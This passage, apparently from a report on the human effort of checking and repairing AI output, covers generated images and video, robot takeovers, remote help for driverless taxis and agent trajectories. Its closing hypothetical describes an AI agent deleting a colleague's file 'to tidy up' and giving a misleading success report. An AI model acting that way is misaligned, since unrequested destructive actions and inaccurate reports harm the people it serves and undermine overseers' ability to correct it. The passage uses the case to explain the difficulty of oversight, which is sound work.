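Collateral changes also build up over successive edits. In *ACEdit* (2026), an AI judge rated pictures after ten edits in a row. It gave the original editor 3.03 out of 5 for avoiding unrequested changes, and an improved version 3.85. Someone who repairs each collateral change with another instruction may therefore introduce new ones.

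### When to retouch and when to start again

These benchmarks score pictures without measuring the work of checking them, so the times below are invented. Suppose someone wants an illustration for a blog post, needs five seconds to judge a picture and accepts half of them. Judging new pictures until one is acceptable takes 5/0.5 = 10 seconds on average. Masking a faulty hand and checking the result takes 25 seconds, so they should ask for a new picture.

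This changes if they have to wait. GPT-Image-2 averaged 154 seconds per attempt in Guo and colleagues' test, so starting again takes (5 + 154)/0.5 = 318 seconds on average. A masked repair takes 25 + 154 = 179 seconds per attempt, so it is quicker if it works more than 56% of the time.

If a client has already approved the portrait and wants only the hand changed, perhaps one new picture in 1,000 would match the approved face, clothes and background. Even if new pictures appeared instantly, checking 1,000 of them at five seconds each would take about 83 minutes, while careful retouching would take half an hour. Starting again is therefore quicker than retouching only when almost any picture will do.

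A chart can be easy to repair even when its errors are hard to find. A reviewer may spot overlapping labels at a glance, but has to compare the chart with its data to find a wrong reading. If the chart's original code is available, fixing the reading may only require changing one number. The alert count will then update automatically if the code calculates it from the readings.

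## Video: finding faults and replacing clips

Repairing a fault in a video means changing every frame where it appears. Film-makers who use AI video mostly avoid this work by regenerating the shot, often dozens of times.

### What it takes to record every fault

*RoboGaze* (2026) describes in detail the work needed to find faults in AI-generated videos of robots handling objects. Developers increasingly use such videos to train and test robots, so a gripper that passes through a cup for a fraction of a second can ruin an otherwise convincing clip. The researchers paid seven people with backgrounds in robotics, computer vision or mechanical engineering to record every visible fault in 914 clips, which lasted from five seconds to two and a half minutes.

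An annotator went through each clip like this:

1. They watched it once to see what was going on.
2. They watched it again to look for possible faults.
3. They moved slowly through each possible fault to set its start and end to a tenth of a second.
4. They described the fault and rated its severity from 1 to 5.

In one 44.5-second clip, for example, the robot's left gripper closes through the rim of a glass instead of around it. The annotators placed this fault between 31.1 and 34.1 seconds.

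One pass took roughly 24 times the clip's running time, or eight minutes for the average clip and five for the median one. The whole project took about 456 hours:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Training the annotators | 49 |
| Two independent passes through all 914 clips | 245 |
| Merging the two sets of labels | 49 |
| Three more passes through 180 clips by senior annotators | 72 |
| Judging fault reports written by AI | 41 |

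The clips total about five hours, so each hour of video took about 90 hours of labour. Even with a single pass, one person could label only 100 minutes of footage in a 40-hour week.

The 14% of clips that ran for more than 40 seconds took nearly half the labelling time because they contained nearly half the footage.

### A quick verdict costs far less

Someone who only has to accept or reject a clip can skip the slow scrubbing and the written descriptions. The researchers didn't time these decisions, but watching an average 20-second clip twice takes 40 seconds, a twelfth of the time a labelling pass takes. Rejecting a clip can be quicker still, because the viewer can stop at the first serious fault, whereas accepting one requires watching to the end.

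Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a clip contained a fault (0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less closely on when a fault began and ended. The time that both annotators marked, divided by the time that at least one of them marked, averaged 0.61. If one person marks 2.4–3.1 seconds and another marks 2.6–3.3, the score is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, even though both have clearly seen the same fault. Much of the disagreement about timing may therefore not matter to someone repairing the fault.

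Longer clips are slower and harder to judge. For clips over 80 seconds, agreement on whether there was a fault fell to 0.63.

A reviewer who looks at only a few still frames to save time will miss many faults. Sampling 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip longer than 40 seconds missed 68% of the faults, which fell entirely between two frames. That is about what one would expect, since the median fault lasted 1.4 seconds and 16 frames from a one-minute clip are about four seconds apart.

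### Marking a fault in time and space

The RoboGaze annotators recorded when a fault happened and described it in words. To repair the fault, or to train software to find similar ones, someone usually also has to mark where it is in the frame.

*GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) had online workers look for faults in 16,356 clips from three video generators, averaging about three seconds each. A worker watched the whole clip, chose a category such as shape, motion or physics, and described the fault. They could then draw a box around it in the first and last frames where it appeared, and the software filled in the boxes for the frames between.

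Two boxes are quick to draw, but they include parts of the picture that have no fault, and a straight path between them would miss a hand that swings out and back. Kang and colleagues also limited workers to five faults per clip so that they would report the obvious ones instead of scrutinising every frame. This suits a dataset about what ordinary viewers notice, but a robot developer might also need to know about less obvious faults.

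*BrokenVideos* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) marks the exact pixels that are damaged. An annotator clicks on the damaged area and on nearby areas to exclude. SAM 2, Meta's video segmentation model, then outlines the damage and tracks it through the later frames. The annotator checks the outline frame by frame and corrects it.

The dataset has 3,254 clips and about 336,000 marked regions, or roughly 103 per clip, even though 80% of the clips have only one or two damaged areas. So a single fault can need dozens of outlines. Meta's annotators took 14 seconds per outline on photographs, and at that rate drawing 103 by hand would take 24 minutes. Tracking removes most of the drawing, but someone still has to check the frames for places where the outline no longer fits the fault.

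### What suggestions do to people's judgement

Software can also suggest when events happen in a video and leave a person to correct the suggestions. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tested this in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, using real, often blurry footage like that from security cameras. Eighteen volunteers each marked when events began and ended in ten videos, named the events and labelled them normal or abnormal. In five of the videos, the software had already filled in suggestions.

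The suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146, and about 72% of the volunteers were faster with them. Finding faults in generated clips is a different task, so the time reduction may not be the same there.

The volunteers left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so they clearly didn't just approve what they saw. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57%, often making more than one of these changes to the same segment. They switched the normal or abnormal label on 32%.

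But they also became more alike. Agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their start times varied 27% less and their end times 42% less. The variety of event names hardly changed, while that of normal and abnormal labels fell slightly.

Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly helped people with timing, though they acknowledge that their small trial can't rule out subtler influence. The rise in agreement doesn't support the timing explanation very well, because the measure compares the labels on 25-second blocks of each video, and moving a boundary by a second or two rarely affects it. Some of the extra agreement probably came from people marking the same events or giving them the same names.

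The volunteers also never deleted a suggestion. Perhaps every suggestion pointed to something worth marking, but the volunteers may have let the software determine what counted as an event. Physicians who corrected tumour outlines, for example, stayed too close to the software's version. The trial had no independent record of what happened in the videos, so it can't show whether the faster labels were more accurate.

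### Sending people to the right part of a recording

Software can save reviewers time on long recordings by choosing which parts they watch. *GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the data-labelling company Centific that flags segments for reasons such as personal information, nudity or a lot of movement. Reviewers jump from one flagged segment to the next. On recordings of one to eight hours, this saved about 30% of the time it would take to watch everything. On 15-minute recordings it saved no time, because false alarms and pauses used up the time gained by skipping.

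A 30% saving lets reviewers cover about 43% more video, but a video generator still produces far more than they can check. Reviewers also miss any problem in a segment the software doesn't flag.

False alarms are a serious problem for AI checkers of generated video too. RoboGaze tested Gemini 3.1 Pro by prompting it to reason step by step and report any faults. The model reported at least one fault in 81% of the fault-free clips, and a person would have to check all of those reports.

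The researchers then built a more elaborate checker, which examines each clip in four-second windows, applies separate prompts for different kinds of fault, and finally rejects poorly supported reports. With the same model, it reported faults in only 9% of the faultless clips. When the researchers scored senior annotators against one another, the annotators reported faults in 7% of the faultless clips in the 180-clip sample.

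The final step does the most to prevent false alarms. When the researchers removed it from a version that ran on the smaller Gemma4-31B, the share of faultless clips with an empty report fell from 86% to 21%. But without this step, the checker also found slightly more of the severe faults (94% instead of 91%), so reducing the time people waste on false alarms may mean missing a few more severe faults.

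The checker still describes faults less accurately than people do. It scored 66 out of 100, compared with 75 for the senior annotators, and the gap was widest for physically impossible events. These results come from models available in spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

### One repair in a hundred frames

Suppose a director wants to replace a mug with a tall glass in a five-second shot. At 24 frames a second, that means changing 120 frames. The glass has to keep its shape as the actor lifts it, disappear behind their fingers at the right moments and blur when it moves quickly. Its shadow has to be longer than the mug's, and the table should be visible through it.

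An image editor could make the change in each frame separately, but small differences between frames would then appear as flicker. If each frame had a 99% chance of matching its neighbours, all 120 would match only 30% of the time. Software that edits video therefore works on many frames together. A typical repair extends masked image editing over time:

1. The person marks the mug in one frame, and tracking software follows it through the others.
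2. They look through the frames and correct the mask where the tracking has slipped, for example where a sleeve covers the mug.
3. A video model redraws the masked area in all the frames together, so that the glass looks the same throughout.
4. The person plays the shot at normal speed to look for flicker, then slowly to check the edges.
5. They also look outside the mask for shadows and reflections that still belong to the mug.

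Checking a repaired clip takes longer than checking a repaired picture. A viewer has to watch the whole shot at least once after each attempt, because a repair that looks perfect in any single frame can still flicker.

People may overlook lighting mistakes. RoboGaze's list of 30 fault types didn't include wrong light or shadows, and annotators recorded only five such faults that didn't belong to any particular object. In a separate test, people who hadn't seen the list described 96 faults in 40 clips. Four didn't fit the list, and lighting came up again among them. Either generators seldom make lighting mistakes or viewers seldom notice them. If viewers seldom notice, an editor can sometimes leave a slightly wrong shadow alone.

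### Film-makers who start again

The makers of Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement generated far more clips than they could use. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025) reports that five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days, before colour adjustments and some quick clean-up. About 100 people worked on the campaign in total, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore's *Coke’s New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips*.

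If the five specialists worked eight hours a day for all 30 days, they had about one minute per clip, including time for writing prompts and assembling the advertisement. Unless other staff or software helped sort the clips, the specialists could only have glanced at most of them. At least one fault remained. Landymore noticed that when Santa waves, his fingers briefly bend into impossible shapes. The team may have missed this or decided it didn't matter.

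Kévin Mendiboure made the science-fiction horror film *Catacombs* alone in a month. In Creative Bloq's *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*, he said it took 3,229 generations and 242 hours of work. That averages about 4.5 minutes per generation, but it doesn't measure how long he spent checking each one, because the generations include still images and some of the hours went into editing and planning.

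Some of his renders took 8 to 18 minutes, and he edited other shots while he waited. He had to edit and generate in parallel anyway, because he could only tell whether a new shot matched its neighbours by putting it next to them. Calm conversations were harder than fights because the AI kept putting the camera on the wrong side of the actors. He spent almost ten hours on one transition of about ten seconds.

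Mendiboure made starting again easier by doing it early. He tested prompts in a fast, low-resolution mode and switched to high quality only when a draft looked right. He also prepared a still image as the starting frame for each shot, and considers these images the most important factor in making the result look real. Correcting a character's costume in one still is much easier than correcting it in the hundreds of frames that follow.

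Reports on two other projects give both the number of generations and the length of the resulting footage. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* describes *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action film that the AI video company Higgsfield made to promote its tools. The first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations. Seitz (2026), in *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*, describes a clip of 3 minutes 38 seconds from director David Bianchi's company. A team of four spent more than 200 hours on it and used 1,200 renders, which cost about $2,500.

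| Project | Generations | Labour per generation | Generations per minute of finished film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's advertisement | 70,000+ | about 1 min (five specialists, eight-hour days) | – |
| *Catacombs* | 3,229, including stills | 4.5 min | – |
| *Hell Grind*, first 25 minutes | 16,181 | – | 647 |
| Bianchi's clip | 1,200 | 10 min | 330 |

Dividing Coca-Cola's 70,000 clips by the 60-second length Creative Bloq gives for the advertisement would exaggerate the waste, because the company made several versions. The labour figures cover different kinds of work. Only the *Hell Grind* figures can be used to compare the footage generated with the footage used. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, so the team generated about 67 hours of footage for a 25-minute film, or 162 times as much as it used.

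### Rejecting a clip that has nothing wrong with it

The 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* contain 253 shots, so the team kept about one generation in 64. The rejected clips may not all have been faulty. Directors of conventional films also reject good takes because they prefer another performance or camera angle.

A film-maker can also keep a clip that doesn't match the request because it suits their taste. Mendiboure planned to show a character's confession in profile, but the AI produced an extreme close-up from above. He found it more moving, so he kept it and changed his plan for the scene. A reviewer who compared the clip with the prompt would have marked the close-up as a fault.

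Redo rates from film-making are therefore a poor measure of how often video models make mistakes. RoboGaze is a better guide, at least for robot videos, and 23% of its clips had no visible fault. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had screened 254 of the clips for quality before they adopted a rule against screening.

### Altering a scene after the actors have gone home

The Netflix-owned studio Eyeline mostly films real actors and then uses AI to change the location, the crowd, the lighting or even the position of the camera, rather than generating whole shots from a prompt. Its vice-president Mohsen Mousavi described this approach at a conference in Turin, as reported by the Russian film site Фильм Про in *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*. Actors can perform on a sparse set under flat light, and artists add the surroundings and reflections later without altering the performance.

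For *Brazil '70*, a drama about the 1970 World Cup, Eyeline combined filmed people, conventional computer graphics and AI-generated material to fill the stadiums with crowds that react to the game. It has also demonstrated moving an entire scene to a different location after filming it without a green screen.

These large changes still need a lot of human work. Mousavi said generative models can do 60–70% of the job. Visual effects artists do the rest, which includes keeping faces stable from frame to frame, reaching the necessary resolution and giving the director full control. Their part may take more than 30–40% of the hours, since it is the work that is difficult for the models.

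Water is still hard to control in generated video. A director may want a wave to break the laws of physics for effect, but generative models give unpredictable results. Eyeline is working on tools that would let artists set the thickness, speed and foam of a liquid at chosen moments without changing the rest of its movement.

Netflix said it had used generative AI on around 300 titles in 2026 by mid-July, and most of that work was in post-production (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*).

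The best-known example is an older one, a scene of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*. TheWrap's *Inside Netflix's Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production* reports that the show's makers had already committed their budget elsewhere and were running out of time. Eyeline made the scene with AI. According to TechCentral, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said this was ten times faster than using traditional tools. He has an interest in reporting a large speedup, and nobody made the scene the traditional way for comparison.

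### When a video is worth repairing

Repair takes less work than starting again when the time to find the faults, fix them and check the result (L + R + V) is less than the inspection time per accepted clip (I/q). For a typical RoboGaze clip, starting again is the better choice. Someone who watches each 20-second clip twice and accepts only the faultless 23% would spend 40/0.23 = 174 seconds per accepted clip. Labelling the faults in one clip took eight minutes on average, before any repair. Someone repairing the clip wouldn't need such exact boundaries and could ignore trivial faults, but they would have to finish all three steps in under 174 seconds for repair to take less work.

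Many of these faults also have no damaged area to repaint. In a third of them, the robot failed at the task by dropping the object, picking up the wrong one or stopping before it had finished. Correcting these failures means generating a different movement, which replaces much of the clip.

AI screening further reduces the effort of starting again. In another part of the RoboGaze study, the researchers generated six versions of each of 40 scenes, and people judged 49% of the clips usable. When the AI checker ranked the six versions, the top-ranked version was usable 78% of the time. A person who watched only the top-ranked versions would watch about 1.3 clips for each usable one, instead of two. The screening cost about ten cents per clip.

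Repairing a clip can make more sense than regenerating it when a director has a take they like. At *Hell Grind*'s rate of 64 generations per shot, watching every 15-second attempt once takes 16 minutes, so the ten-minute repair of the tea-pouring clip would be worthwhile if the extra finger was the only fault. But someone who can reject most attempts after three seconds needs only about three minutes, which again makes regenerating faster. Regenerating may also produce a better performance, which a repair can't.

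Reshooting filmed material means bringing back the actors and crew. A one-day reshoot with 30 people would take 240 hours of labour, so an artist could spend several weeks on a repair and still use less labour. This is probably why Eyeline's tools are useful even though the models leave so much for people to finish.

Better editing tools are therefore making people more likely to repair footage instead of replacing it, but mainly when they want to keep a particular performance or shot. In the evidence from 2026, however, film-makers still replaced most of the generated clips they didn't like, and cheap drafts and automatic screening make replacement easier.

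Replacing faulty clips still leaves a larger share of accepted clips faulty than repairing them does. At RoboGaze's fault rate of 77%, a reviewer who catches nine faults in ten would leave about 8% of accepted clips faulty by repairing and 25% by replacing. A missed fault in an advertisement may be a strange hand for half a second, but at the 25% rate, one in four demonstrations in a set of robot training videos would show something wrong.

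## Robot actions: taking over while the machine moves

Unlike a generated video, a robot's physical action can't be edited or discarded after it has happened. If a robot is about to drop a glass beaker, the person overseeing it can take over before the beaker falls, clear up the glass and replace the beaker afterwards, or accept the result.

In a takeover, a person has to notice the problem, diagnose it and fix it in the few seconds before it causes damage. They can't know when those seconds will come, so they have to watch the whole time. Each minute of robot action therefore takes a minute of a person's time, unless one person can watch several robots or software can call them when a robot needs help. People who train robots and driverless taxi companies have tried both.

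### The takeover loop

Many robots first learn by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation), and a model learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images. But small errors lead the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered. If the gripper closes slightly too far to the left, the beaker tilts, and the demonstrations may not include anyone straightening it.

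Such errors are hard to avoid. A robot that receives 50 commands a second carries out 10,000 of them in 200 seconds. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, about 63% of attempts would contain at least one error. The robot therefore has to learn how to recover, and takeovers supply the examples:

1. The robot attempts a task using its current policy, the software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.
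2. A person watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to make a mistake.
3. They straighten the beaker by remote control, then finish the task or hand control back.
4. The system records what the cameras saw and how the person moved the robot.
5. Someone notes whether the attempt succeeded and prepares the scene for the next one.
6. Developers add the recordings to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

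This loop grew out of DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert supplies the right actions for the situations the robot ends up in. In HG-DAgger, which researchers tested on simulated and real cars, the person also decides when to take over. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, explains how later methods reduced the amount of watching people have to do. With ThriftyDAgger, software calls a person when the situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, up to a set number of calls. Sirius collects takeovers from robots that are already doing useful work. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, notes that such corrections also reduce the number of complete demonstrations people have to give.

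### Return on human effort

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, argue that people can't watch large fleets for long because they get tired and can't concentrate on many robots at once. They propose a measure called return on human effort. For M people and N robots, it is the expected value of

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping).

Suppose two people oversee ten robots, and each finished task earns one point of reward. If the robots finish 500 tasks and need 99 minutes of help, the return is (2/10) × 500/(99 + 1) = 1. If better software directs people to the robots that need them most, and the same 500 tasks take only 49 minutes of help, the return doubles to 2.

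Hoque and colleagues' method of assigning people to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives in tests with 100 simulated robots. It normally sends people first to robots that can't continue, then to those in unfamiliar situations, and then to those at risk of failing. But early in training it leaves stuck robots idle, because people can improve the policy more by demonstrating than by picking up fallen robots.

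The measure counts only the time people spend helping. It leaves out the time they spend waiting for a call, which their employer still has to pay for. It is therefore better for comparing ways to share out help than for estimating how much labour a fleet needs.

### Corrections for π∗0.6

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from human takeovers and from its own attempts. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second model learns from these results to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. An action is labeled "good" if it brings success closer than predicted, and human corrections always get this label. The robot model trains on both good and bad actions, each with its text label, and receives the "good" label as an instruction during later attempts.

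In the box assembly task, the robot folds a flat cardboard sheet into a box, sticks on a label and puts the box in a crate. The researchers ran two rounds of training, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Hourly output fell after the first round but was twice the original after the second. The robot then succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling within the ten-minute limit. Training on the robot's own experience also more than doubled hourly output for making espresso drinks and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures.

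Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts but not how many hours people spent correcting the robot. Their tasks last 5–15 minutes, so watching the 720 box attempts with takeovers would take 60–180 hours. People would steer the robot for only part of that time. People also had to label the outcomes of all 1,920 attempts and prepare the scene for each.

The corrections may not have caused most of the improvement. Without any takeovers, hourly output in T-shirt folding rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, the robot reached 97% success, also without takeovers. Success labels alone can therefore remove a fault. Similarly, when people corrected descriptions of video clips, yes-or-no answers produced most of the gain.

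Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They note that a takeover disrupts the attempt and does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

### Two people for twelve robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around saving human labour. A floor operator walks among twelve robots with a Bluetooth keyboard, resets the scenes and presses a key when a robot is about to fail. That robot's camera feed then appears in the virtual-reality headset of a teleoperator, who makes the correction. Learning to teleoperate well can take weeks or months, so the teleoperator only makes corrections.

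Two people for twelve robots comes to ten minutes of labour per robot-hour. The table shows how many tasks per hour the robots completed successfully:

| Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 10 | 19 | 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 13 | 18 | 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 14 | 20 | 37 |

The final success rate was 80% for the refrigerator task and at least 90% for the others, including a fourth task that needed only one round.

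After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but took longer on each attempt. The corrections had taught them how to recover from mistakes, but they still made them. By the second round, they were producing more clean attempts to learn from, and they also became faster.

Although people can't edit a robot's action itself, its recording is fairly easy to edit, and software also does this automatically before training. The software keeps the parts where the robot makes progress or recovers, and cuts the parts where the robot idles or causes a failure. With the same number of human corrections, adding these edited recordings multiplied the gain in hourly output by 1.2 to 3.4.

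In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one person supervises four robots while an AI agent handles recoveries, such as picking up a pen again after a bad grip. People took 64 hours to demonstrate a task 600 times, or 6.4 minutes per demonstration. Supervising the robots while they collected 600 recordings took 6–7 hours, or about 40 seconds per recording. Adding 300 initial demonstrations and 600 recordings from simulation brought the total to 1,500 recordings for 38–39 hours of labour. The true labour total may be higher if these hours leave out work such as building the simulated scenes.

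### When the person is no better than the robot

Labelling every human correction as good is risky. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, judged by how well a fully trained policy could be expected to do after each action. This test may underrate people who were following a different but workable plan. Even so, the results suggest that training should treat corrections as useful hints rather than the right answer.

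The handover itself can also cause errors. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites a study in which robot hands jumped when their position didn't match the person's at takeover, and performed worse afterward.

The timing of corrections also matters, at least for some training methods. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares corrections that people made after a mistake with corrections made just before one. Before training on corrections, the robots had learned from very few demonstrations and succeeded in an average of 16% of attempts across four tasks. Standard training on corrections raised this to 37% with late corrections and 40% with early ones. A new method based on preferences reached only 31% with late corrections but 54% with early ones. Standard training on a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well, at 52%. The success rates for individual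 tasks are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Early correction also makes the supervisor's judgement harder to check, because nobody can be sure the robot would have made a mistake if the supervisor hadn't taken over.

### Putting the scene back

A robot usually can't retry a task until the objects are back in their starting positions, whereas someone who rejects a generated picture can simply ask for another. Hoque and colleagues call a reset "hard" if it needs a person and "soft" if it doesn't, as when a new bin arrives on an assembly line. Some resets also use up material. A person can unfold a T-shirt for another attempt, but replacing a spilled drink takes new ingredients.

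Starting again takes more labour when someone has to reset the scene first. If watching an attempt takes 70 seconds, resetting the scene takes 30, and the robot succeeds 80% of the time, starting again takes an average of (70 + 30)/0.8 = 125 seconds of labour per success. A 20-second takeover takes much less labour if it saves the attempt.

HELP's results suggest that resets could pile up quickly. A robot that completes 42 refrigerator tasks an hour at an 80% success rate makes about 52 attempts an hour. If all twelve robots worked at that pace, the floor operator would have less than six seconds for each reset, so the hourly figures probably leave out the time robots spend waiting.

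A simulation can restore a scene instantly. For each of 240 failures by a simulated robot in *FailPoint-X* (2026), operators repeatedly returned to the same moment before the failure and tried to rescue the task, until they had ten accepted recoveries. This took 2,799 attempts, and about 88% succeeded. Software checked whether each rescue had worked, so no reviewer needed to replay it. With real robots, people would have had to put the objects back in almost exactly the same positions thousands of times.

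### What people are asked to judge

A takeover is one of four ways in which people judge robots in Wan and colleagues' survey:

| Method | What the person looks at | What they provide | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two recorded attempts | Which one is better | Watching both |
| Scoring | One recorded attempt | A curve from 0 to 1 showing progress at each moment | Going through the recording in detail |
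| Intervention | A robot at work | A takeover and the right action | Watching throughout, then steering |
| Validation | A generated or simulated attempt | Whether it ends as the real one would | Judging both the robot and the realism of the scene |

Wan and colleagues conclude that human judgements best reflect what a task is meant to achieve, but are expensive and therefore scarce. Developers use them to train automatic judges. HELP, for example, trains a model on the moments when the floor operator pressed the takeover key, so software can request some takeovers itself. An automatic judge is cheap to use but becomes less reliable in situations unlike those it learned from.

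### Judging an attempt before the robot makes it

The fourth method could solve the problem of timing. A simulator can show the attempt in advance, as can a world model, which generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. A person can then pause and replay the attempt. A simulated failure breaks nothing and needs no physical reset. In an ordinary simulator, a program can also check whether the beaker ended up in the refrigerator, much as a test checks code.

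A person usually has to watch and judge the videos that world models generate. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, in which a person decides whether robots succeeded in generated videos of normal, unusual and deliberately difficult conditions. For GigaWorld-1, people rate the robot's success and the video's realism together on a single four-level scale, and a model trained on their ratings then rates far more videos than they could watch. As with RoboGaze's clips, judging the outcome takes much less time than recording every fault.

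This depends on what Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation, meaning that a simulated attempt succeeds or fails just as the real one would. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts would succeed on the real robot, and the simulation shows success for 57 of those 60 and for 12 of the 40 that would fail. A viewer who judges every video perfectly would approve 69 attempts, of which 12 (17%) would fail on the real robot. More viewing could not reduce that share, because the error is in the simulation. To measure the error, someone also has to run real attempts, with the watching and resetting they involve.

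The video's initial conditions can also be wrong. If it shows the beaker two centimetres from where it actually stands, the robot's grip may fail. Liquids may be particularly risky, since film-makers also find generated water hard to control. Simulated attempts are therefore useful for rejecting bad policies and finding situations worth testing, but they are much weaker grounds for letting a robot act unsupervised where a mistake could do serious damage.

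### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can't undo a mistake on the road, so companies have people who can help a car remotely, though most of these people never drive it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares their answers, including how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the helper.

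| Company | One-way delay | Can a helper move the car directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Only at 2 mph to clear a lane; never used outside training |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | Up to 333 ms | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, up to 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
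| Aurora (trucks) | Not disclosed | No |

Aurora explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that a truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway, if its request for help gets no answer. Motional's letter describes how help normally works. A car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops safely and sends the helper a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The helper approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car's software checks whether the manoeuvre is safe before carrying it out.

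While the car waits, the helper can change its plan almost as one would edit a sentence. The method fails in an emergency, when there is no time to wait. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres during a 250-millisecond delay and 67 metres in five seconds. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car alone is responsible for avoiding collisions.

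### How many cars one helper can support

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. There was one helper for every 43 vehicles, but not all vehicles are on the road at once. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars would be driving at any moment, or 17 per helper.

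Waymo's helpers answer one request at a time, from any car, and then return to a common pool to wait for the next, so nobody watches 17 cars at once. Monitoring the cars would take far more people. According to a comment published by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

Waymo's figures also give a rough upper limit on the helpers' labour. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 paid trips, including time spent waiting. At 20 mph, that is about 3.5 minutes per hour of driving, compared with HELP's ten minutes per robot-hour. The total labour per trip is higher because Waymo's figure leaves out mechanics and other staff in each city.

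None of the seven companies disclosed how often helpers step in. If each request took a helper 30 seconds, Waymo's staff could answer at most 3.5 requests per trip. The real number may be much lower, since Waymo reports that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. The type of help has also changed at Motional, where unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices.

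### What can still be corrected after the car has moved

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote helper, and its own check didn't catch the error.

Once the car had passed the bus, a helper could not undo the violation or the danger to the children, and could only influence what the car did next. A helper can suggest a new route or propose that the car back up and try again. Tesla's helpers can also move a stopped car slowly out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. If remote help fails, Motional can send staff to the car. Waymo has a team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

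Stopping the car doesn't always make it safe, either. Waymo developed its 2 mph tool for cars that have stopped fully or partly in a lane of a high-speed road, where waiting for a person to arrive could be dangerous.

The companies record remote sessions and review them after a crash. When a helper could have handled a session better, May Mobility turns it into a training simulation. Motional can also train its cars on the routes its helpers approve, so a correction on one trip may prevent a mistake on a later one.

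## Long agent trajectories: reading the record and undoing the actions

An AI agent working on a computer may take hundreds of actions to fulfil one request, such as opening files, filling in forms, sending messages and changing databases. Its trajectory is the ordered record of what it saw, reasoned and did. A person overseeing the agent may have to read a record as long as a book and then deal with actions that, like a robot's, have already happened.

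### How one early assumption spoils the rest

Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an agent to invite everyone who gave more than £500 last year to a dinner, and to book a room. The agent takes these steps:

1. It searches the shared folder and finds two spreadsheets, "Donors 2025" and "Donors 2025 (2)".
2. It opens "Donors 2025" and assumes that the other file is a copy.
3. It filters the list and finds 84 people who gave more than £500.
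4. It books a room for 100 and pays a £400 deposit.
5. It marks the 84 people as invited in the charity's contact database.
6. It emails the invitations.
7. It deletes "Donors 2025 (2)" to tidy up.
8. It reports that it has invited 84 donors and booked a room.

The corrected list, "Donors 2025 (2)", contained 120 people who had given more than £500. The agent invited 75 of them, missed 45, and invited nine who had given less.

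The final report only describes the agent's work, which is now spread over a database, a booking system, a folder and 84 inboxes. Changing 84 to 120 in the report would still leave nine people with invitations they shouldn't have, 45 without invitations they should have, and a room that is too small.

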